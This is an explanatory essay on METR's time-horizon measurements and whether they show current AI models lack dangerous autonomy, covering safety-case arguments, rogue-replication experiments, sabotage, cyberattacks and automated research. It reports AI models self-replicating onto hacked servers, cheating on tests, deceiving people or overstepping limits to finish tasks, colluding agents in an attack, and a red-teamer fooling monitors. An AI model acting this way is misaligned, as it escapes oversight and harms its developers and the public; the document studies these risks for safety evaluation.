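# Time horizons and agent unreliability as evidence that current AI models lack dangerous autonomy

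## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and writes text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Engineers call the software that runs this loop a scaffold. If someone asks an agent to repair a broken program, the scaffold sends the request to the model, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output, which the model uses to write its next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps. The scaffold also manages the model's memory, because a long job produces more text than the model can take in at once.

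Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count as a catastrophe something like billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They write that it could be caused by people misusing AI, by AI systems acting by themselves, or by both together. Autonomy matters to this risk because a model that only answers questions still needs somebody willing and able to act on the answers, while an agent might not. Dangerous autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human help, a course of action that could end in catastrophe.

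Researchers disagree about whether current models have dangerous autonomy. The best-known argument that they do not comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, sometimes before release. METR's staff take the prospect of an AI takeover seriously, but through at least 2025 they judged that agents were too unreliable over long tasks to bring one about.

### The premises

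Put in order, the reasoning has three premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by an AI acting on its own would need coherent action sustained over days or longer.
2. Tests show that current models fail at work of that length.
3. The tests do not badly understate what the models could do.

If all three hold, current models lack dangerous autonomy. This conclusion expires as models improve, so someone has to establish it again every few months.

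Premise 1 is more about the world than about the models. METR has focused on two developments it regards as precursors to a takeover. One is the automation of AI research to the point where progress speeds up enormously. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself to computers its developers do not control and supports itself there. The fullest statement of the argument is in METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. There, METR reasoned that an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations" than the tests contained.

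In premise 1, "days" has to mean days of human work, or the premise does not connect with the test results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is measured by how long a human expert takes to do it, and that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's own running time is a poor measure of its ability, because it could run for a week without making progress or finish a week of human work in an afternoon.

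Premise 2 comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reported that agents at the time seemed to struggle with "stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than they lacked the skill for any single step. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually one half. The latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), they put the time horizons of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week.

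If we take "days" at face value, premise 2 more or less fails for self-contained software tasks with a checkable answer. A defender has to rely on work that takes longer than a week, is messier, or leaves less room for failure. Some evidence supports this defense. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

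An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous. If it fails nine times in ten, it still succeeds once, and a developer may run thousands of copies. The argument therefore works only if a failed attempt attracts attention and gets the agent shut down. That seems reasonable for an agent trying to rent servers with stolen money, but it is less obvious for an agent making quiet attempts where nobody is looking.

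As for premise 3, a test can understate a model in several ways. The scaffold may be poor. The scorers may mark a trick as a failure when the trick reveals real ability. The test suite may run out of hard tasks before the model runs out of skill. Or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for each of these:

- OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which METR tried in place of its usual one, appeared to make the model do worse.
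- Counting the model's exploits of the scoring as successes raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, too little to change the conclusion.
- METR judged that meaningfully higher scores were still possible on its tasks.
- A review of the model's written reasoning turned up no evidence of sandbagging, though METR called its own evidence on this point weak.

METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities, and had not verified them independently.

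METR's more general reason for premise 3 is that test scores usually overstate what agents can do outside the laboratory. Agents that could solve hard, hour-long coding problems were "simultaneously making catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party". METR therefore treated its test scores as a rough upper bound on real-world ability.

METR explicitly limited its conclusion to six months. It extended the trend in time horizons aggressively into the future and found that the projected models still fell short of what it thought a catastrophe would take. Even the six-month conclusion assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.

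### Inability, supervision and good behaviour

Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, a case for safety that rests on a system being unable to do the harm, whatever it tries. This is a strong claim because it has to hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

They distinguish it from a control argument, which concedes that the system might do harm if left to itself and relies on monitoring and restrictions to prevent it, and from a trustworthiness argument, which concedes that the system could do great harm and holds that it reliably behaves as its developers intend. A toddler cannot rob a bank. A prisoner could, but for the walls. A bank clerk could do it tomorrow and doesn't. (Clymer and colleagues add a category for the further future, in which people defer to AI advisers who have earned enough credibility to vouch for other AI systems.)

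In a standard inability argument, testers first list the ways a system, or someone using it, might cause a catastrophe. They then devise proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans either. They train the system on these tasks, to rule out lack of practice as the reason for failure, and see whether it still fails. METR's long software tasks serve roughly as the proxy tasks, though METR tests models largely as the developer supplies them. Clymer and colleagues identify scaffolding as a weakness in the argument. Testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, so they have to argue that theirs is close enough to what a determined outsider would build.

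A major advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require knowing what the model is disposed to do. METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (whether its goals and conduct matched what its developers wanted). It could leave this out because a model that cannot carry out a takeover poses no takeover risk, whatever its goals.

The argument's drawback is that it stops working once models become dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers' early safety cases would rest on inability, for which relatively well-established methods exist. It also predicted that systems would eventually cross dangerous thresholds and developers would then need other arguments. Those arguments had no well-established methods to support them when the paper appeared.

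### Who has made the argument

In February 2025 METR thought it "unlikely that GPT-4.5 poses large risks", and based this belief primarily on its general understanding of the OpenAI model's capabilities and limitations, and only partly on tests. By August it relied much more on the time horizon. In its report on GPT-5, METR (2025) considered automated AI research, rogue replication and the strategic sabotage of safety work. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and concluded that the model did not pose catastrophic risks by those routes. The November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max repeated the reasoning for research automation and rogue replication, and called the overall risk of takeover from on-trend OpenAI agents over the following six months "very low". METR disclosed at the top of both the August and November reports that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve them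 before publication.

Developers have argued similarly about their own models. In 2025 Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low but not negligible", in the words of a review by METR (2025). Its February 2026 risk report argued more directly from inability, saying that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. But the model had by then reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, and the company based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026), which had done most to develop the argument, wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This objection concerns premises 2 and 3 and leaves open whether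 the conclusion was true.

METR's position became more qualified during 2026. Four leading developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond fairly closely to inability, trustworthiness and control. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR therefore still relied partly on inability, but its claim had narrowed from agents being unable to start a rogue deployment to their being unable to sustain one against a serious effort to remove it.

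In June, reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) still regarded capability as "a more important limiting factor" than alignment for catastrophic loss of control. But the model had cheated so often on the tests that METR did not consider any of the model's time-horizon figures robust. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from these models "were low", and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Across these reports, METR's conclusion changed much less than the strength of the evidence for it.

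### Who rejects it, and at which premise

Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR in early 2026 but writes in a personal capacity, questions premise 1 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra argues that hardly any work has to be done as one long task. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can usually divide a project of many months into pieces of a few weeks and work on them in parallel. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. A catastrophe could then take months of work in total without any single agent having to stay coherent for months.

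Cotra does not think this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from a sense of the whole project that a task list doesn't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that they don't need it might itself be a two-month task. Premise 1 still holds in a weaker form, in which only the planning is long and indivisible.

In July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, strengthened the doubt. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although their developers had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, admits to starting with a "fundamentally incorrect" picture of what had happened.

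Others would object to premise 2 on the grounds that people have focused on the wrong tests. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that models could carry out such an attack. On this view, a model can fail at long general tasks but still pass the shorter, specialised ones that a particular kind of harm requires.

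A third camp accepts that the argument was sound for earlier models but thinks it no longer holds, or soon will not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck between present systems and AI that improves itself ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), and writes that "we are running out of time". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI has sped up the work of Anthropic's researchers tenfold. In 2025, METR named about that level of speedup as a precursor to takeover, and expected that reaching it would require nearly full automation of engineering, with minimal human oversight. If Cotra's estimate is close to right, premise 1 largely does not apply to this path to catastrophe, because the researchers are still there to keep the work coherent.

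Critics on the opposite side think that people infer too much ability from the tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the widespread use of the time-horizon chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. These objections don't weaken premise 3 and if anything strengthen it, since they imply that the tests overstate ability rather than understate it. They do affect the rider, because if the tests exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work, the conclusion may hold for longer than the trend in horizons suggests.

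## What a catastrophe would demand of an autonomous AI

How much coherent action a catastrophe would require depends on how the AI would cause it. Hiding on rented servers for months, for example, is much harder than slipping a single flaw into the developer's code. A step doesn't require long coherence if the agent can hand it to a fresh copy or return to it later, and it doesn't require much reliability if the agent can easily retry it. Premise 1 therefore depends on the steps that can't be handed off, resumed later or easily retried.

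### Measuring AI by the length of human work

Before METR, Richard Ngo also described AI by the length of human work it can match. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposed a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a "t-AGI" is a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t for the task. A 1-hour AGI would have to be able to give legal opinions and run errands online, a 1-day AGI to negotiate business deals and develop new apps, and a 1-month AGI to found a startup or supervise a large project.

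Ngo's scale is far more demanding than METR's time horizon. It requires a system to beat most experts at most things, rather than succeed half the time on tasks that mostly involve software. A model with a horizon of one working week is therefore not a "1-week AGI". Ngo's scale also covers much of what a takeover might involve, such as raising money or predicting an opponent's next move, which METR's tasks largely leave out.

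Ngo expected AI to have difficulty staying coherent over time. The longer a task runs, the further the model gets from the situations in its training. Long tasks also take more computing power and more real time to train on, so developers can collect fewer examples. But Ngo thought that people can almost always break projects of more than a year into parts that don't require understanding the whole project. This is close to Cotra's objection to premise 1.

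Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would pass the early replication tests that evaluators had run on GPT-4, but would not be able to copy itself out of secure servers or avoid detection if cloud providers tried to find it. Ngo also predicted that the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". METR held roughly the same view at the end of 2025.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a worst case for how long the time horizons of OpenAI's models could be by April 2026. It estimated how fast those horizons had been growing, assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models internally 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR then settled on 20 hours as a conservative upper bound, partly because of confidential information from OpenAI.

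A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language-model service that survives hardware failures. METR also expected the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, to be about four times shorter, so the model would fail more than a fifth of the time at day-long tasks. METR judged such a model too unreliable for either rogue replication or the automation of AI research, but gave no figure for how reliable it would need to be.

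METR had set a different threshold for GPT-5 in August. It judged further development unlikely to be dangerous as long as the next improvement was no bigger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this reasoning risked being circular, because the assurance applies to future models only if they are not much more capable.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week is roughly twice the 20 hours that METR considered safe. The 2025 reports therefore don't establish whether current models are dangerously autonomous. Any case for premise 1 now has to rest on an analysis of the routes to catastrophe.

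### Rogue replication

To replicate, an agent has to copy its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) off its developer's servers. It then has to find computers with suitable chips, break into them or pay for them, install itself, and keep the copies running while people try to shut them down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a benchmark called RepliBench that tests the component skills of self-replication, which are obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, deploying the model on new computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. That is a fairly weak standard, since an agent that succeeds 7% of the time on a single try would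 meet it. The paper also cites AISI's finding that measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the improvement appeared only in "controlled, simplified environments".

RepliBench scores each skill separately, so it can't show whether an agent could use them in sequence. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a server, extract its login details and install a working copy of a language model there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

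The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download. The Qwen models copied their own.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Copy answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
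| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

Opus 4 could already break in easily, but it failed at the more tedious work of moving a very large file and getting the software to run. The large improvement over nine months was in that work. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to a 33% success rate for GPT-5.4.

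Air and colleagues also let the copies make further copies of themselves. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different weakness each time. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

This is a problem for premise 1. Each new copy started over with the original prompt, so no single agent had to stay coherent for much more than an hour, however long the chain. A chain can also continue even if most attempts fail. When agents had to launch the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy that could try 16 similar servers before anyone removed it would leave one successor on average. If each copy could try more than 16, the population would grow.

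But few servers are like these. Each had one easy weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where a successful attacker could read them. The agents also had their target's address. In reality they would have to find servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with powerful enough chips, which Air and colleagues consider the likely main bottleneck. An agent running on a frontier model would also have to steal its own weights first, or spread a weaker model instead.

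This probably explains why *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, could still state in June that agents were not yet capable of fully autonomous replication using publicly available techniques. It relied on AISI's work from 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test with slightly more opposition, in which an automated process periodically shuts down services while the agent is running them. A person who is looking for the agent and can change tactics would be much harder to withstand.

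The parts of replication that still seem to require an agent to stay coherent for a long time are earning or stealing enough to keep going and staying ahead of investigators. An agent can't easily restart these tasks from a short prompt, because its next step depends on what it has already done and who may have noticed. Agents were also weak in these areas in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the *Frontier Risk Report* on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries.

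Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat replication as a threshold that triggers safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its precautions, originally listed replication as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Both companies made these changes while the test results were getting worse from a safety point of view. METR kept replication as one of its two main precursors to a takeover.

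### Sabotage inside an AI company

An agent working inside an AI company already has computing power, credentials and a reason to be there. To do serious damage, it would have to find a place where a small change matters, such as security code or the results of a safety test. It would then have to make the change while appearing to do its job, and prevent anyone from tracing the problem later.

None of this has to take long. The agent can wait for a good opportunity, and if a reviewer finds the flaw, it may look like an ordinary bug. But a campaign across many sessions would need coherence, because the agents would have to remember what they had already done or independently arrive at the same plan. Any notes they left for each other would be evidence.

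Time horizons are a poor guide to sabotage. METR's November 2025 report left out most sabotage of AI companies because METR had found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds to cover. METR did consider whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might have sabotaged METR's own tests, and thought this much less likely because the model's 80% time horizon was probably under two hours. For sabotage at OpenAI, METR relied on the company's assurances that it did not depend on the model for critical safety work and kept some human oversight over security-critical tasks. These assurances concern how OpenAI controls the model, so the argument would still hold if the model had a longer time horizon, but not if OpenAI changed how it used the model.

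According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed no significant risk of acting autonomously in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This definition covers short tasks as well as long ones, because the agent need not carry out the whole catastrophe itself. For example, it might weaken a safeguard in an afternoon, and a different system could exploit the weakness a year later.

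In spring 2026, a METR researcher tested the safeguards from inside Anthropic by playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would find it very hard to evade the monitors.

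The sabotage was thus easier to carry out than to plan unseen. A model that could do more of the planning without writing it down would remove much of this protection, even if it were no better at long tasks.

METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is some reassurance about deliberate campaigns, but less about the damage an agent might do while pursuing an ordinary goal, such as disabling a monitor that is blocking its work.

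### A large cyberattack

In a cyberattack, the attacker finds and exploits a weakness, moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, and then steals data or causes damage. The early steps suit current agents unusually well because the feedback is quick and clear. If an exploit fails, another agent can try something else.

In cybersecurity, agents don't have to run for days to do expert work. AISI found that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require at least ten years' experience, in 2025. In 2023 they had been at the level of an apprentice with less than one year's experience. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other organisations rely on, so one break-in can reach many victims.

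Large attacks can also use many agents, as the July attack on Hugging Face did. If the agents can share what they find, none of them needs to understand the whole operation. A self-copying program needs even less coordination, because each copy can do the same short job on a different target.

Breaking into many computers is far from causing a catastrophe as Clymer and colleagues define it. The attacker has to choose and reach systems whose failure would be harmful enough to meet that definition, decide when to reveal the attack, and do enough damage before the owners repair the systems. This may take a lot of planning, though probably much less than running a hidden population of AI systems for months. A fast attack also needs less stealth, since it only has to finish before the defenders respond.

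People could supply the missing planning, so a model that lacks dangerous autonomy can still be dangerous. Air and colleagues expect that state-backed groups and criminals would have reasons to release self-copying agents, and the hardware for the paper's experiments cost only about $1 to $8 an hour to rent. This is a good objection to inferring from short time horizons that AI can't contribute to a catastrophe, but it doesn't refute premise 1, which covers only an AI acting on its own.

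### Automated AI research

An AI that speeds up AI research could cause harm indirectly, because better models could arrive faster than people can test or prepare for them. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

Research involves choosing a question, writing the code for an experiment, running it, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Almost all of this work can stop and restart, and failed experiments mostly waste time and computing power. The work also does not have to be secret, since the company wants it done. Deciding which lines of research to pursue requires the most long-term thinking, and human researchers can keep doing that while agents do more of the rest.

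How much autonomy this route requires therefore depends on where the danger threshold lies. METR set it at a tenfold speedup of researchers, which it thought would require nearly full automation because of the time people spend checking the work. If reviewing and correcting the AI's work takes a fraction *r* of the original time, the speedup can't exceed 1/*r*. METR estimated that detailed checking takes more than a tenth of the original time in at least some areas, which limits the speedup there to less than tenfold.

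Anthropic's threshold, in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, concerns how fast its models improve, not how fast researchers work. Cotra explains that Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

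Twofold sounds much milder than tenfold, but Cotra argues that the two are close. The capability of a model depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add:

*g*(capability) = *g*(computing power) + *g*(efficiency)

If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to provide all the extra progress. If each originally contributed half, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If efficiency originally contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI and uses a range of two to three.

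Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't directly give them more of it. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. To make discoveries two to three times as fast by adding only labour, researchers would need four to nine times as much of it. Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones.

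Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and a different model of research could change it a lot. If it is roughly right, Anthropic's and METR's thresholds describe nearly the same situation. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, and Cotra reads METR's latest assessment as evidence that it already has.

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with METR's earlier reasoning unless researchers now check much less of the work in detail, or AI does much of the checking. In either case, the speedup doesn't require an agent that can run a months-long research programme alone. In a related criticism, METR argued that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A test of whether a model can replace a junior researcher could miss this acceleration, because a model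 may make researchers much faster without being able to replace any of them.

OpenAI also has a threshold for AI self-improvement. In November 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the "High" level in that category, although it was treating the model as High in biology. The rating is consistent with METR's view of the model at the time, but it is too old to be strong evidence about the models of late 2026.

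### Whether one success is enough

The 50% horizon is too strict a test for some steps, because an attacker who can make many attempts with little effort may need only one to succeed. This matters most in the search for software weaknesses, where an agent can often practise on its own copy of the software without anyone seeing it fail.

Once the agent is inside a system, though, the advantage shifts towards the defender. The agent has to avoid detection every day, because being noticed once may be enough for the defender to stop it. Failed attempts can also alert people, so the agent can't count on many equally good chances. Most test tasks don't include anyone trying to stop the agent, which is the best reason to think that a real operation would be harder than a test of the same length.

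METR's distinction between starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one fits this pattern. In spring 2026, premise 1 was still fairly strong for an AI that had to sustain a rogue deployment, but much weaker for one that only had to start it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The reply also assumes that the defender is watching for intrusions. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each replication in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. They expect detection to be difficult because the agents varied how they transferred and set up the model, and because large file transfers and new AI servers are routine in companies that work with AI. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, but that more capable agents may learn to pace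 their activity and disguise it as legitimate work. An agent that can't survive a determined investigation by a leading AI company might still run for quite a while on the servers of a company that isn't looking for it.

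## How a task-completion time horizon is measured

METR's time-horizon tests measure how difficult a software task an agent can finish, not how long it could survive on a careless company's servers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR has since changed many of the tasks, but the steps are much the same. It collects tasks, times people on them, runs agents on them and fits a curve to the results.

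### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended machine-learning research problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. The other 66, from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these because the earliest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, could do essentially none of the longer tasks.

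| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster without changing what it does |

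Every task is self-contained, with instructions and files that give a competent outsider what they need to start. A program scores the result, so "success" has to be something a program can check.

Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which the tasks differ from real work. The tasks involve no other agents, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. A single mistake has serious consequences in very few tasks, partly because such tasks would have made it more expensive to time people. An agent can usually undo a mistake, but it couldn't undo alerting a fraud investigator.

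### Timing people

METR hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in the relevant field and gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that lacked a usable measurement.

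METR calculates a task's baseline time as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Experts' times tend to differ by multiples, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted the models' results better.

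METR left out people's failed attempts when it estimated how long tasks take, although these made up nearly half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. People often failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom or an interruption, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to abandon a difficult task and start another. But some failed because the task was hard. Leaving those attempts out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the agents' horizons look shorter too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

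Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to the contractors themselves. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although they could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, again because of the pay scheme. Still, many of the contractors failed at these tasks too, which is a reason not to treat a 50% failure rate as a sign that an agent is less reliable than a person.

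### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, where it picks a scaffold and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set of test tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task, for a total of about 1,000.

Each run counts as either a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets a pass mark, which on RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then looks for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

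Repeated runs also show how much an agent's failures depend on luck. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, roughly where METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate here mostly reflects which tasks the model could do, rather than luck from one run to the next.

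This matters for the objection that an agent needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, they would have produced a success on at most about two-thirds of the tasks. An agent therefore can't count on getting past a particular obstacle by trying again. An attacker with many possible targets is better off, because it can look for the kind of obstacle it reliably gets past.

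### Fitting the curve

METR now has a baseline time and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve to them, which is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from ten hours to twenty. The formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

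where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's baseline time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, then *p* is one half, whatever the slope. (METR writes the same curve as the logistic function of *β* × (log *h* − log *t*).)

For each agent, METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variations of one another, so METR weights each task in a family of *n* similar tasks by 1/√*n*. Sixteen variations of one puzzle then count as much as four unrelated tasks.

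The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the general formula, which for 80% becomes

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Take two invented agents, A and B, which both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of 2. A's 80% horizon is 8 × 1/4, or two hours. B's is 8 × (1/4)^(1/2), which is 8 × 1/2, or four hours. The formula predicts these success rates:

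| Length of task | Agent A (slope 1) | Agent B (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 6% |

The slope determines how much the odds of success fall each time a task doubles in length. A's odds halve, from 4 to 1 on a two-hour task to 2 to 1 on a four-hour task and even on an eight-hour task. B's odds fall to a quarter with each doubling.

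A and B would look equally capable if we compared only their 50% horizons. But B would be much better at an operation with many short steps that all have to succeed, while A would be more likely to complete a very long task if it could keep finding new ones to try. The difference is even larger at high success rates. According to the formula, the 99% horizon is about five minutes for A and 48 minutes for B. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for real models because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

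In the original study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. Some of this gap probably comes from the fitting, because a few stray failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve.

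The logistic curve also assumes that multiplying human time by ten makes a task harder for AI by the same amount at any length. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If so, an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

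### From 170 tasks to 200 hours

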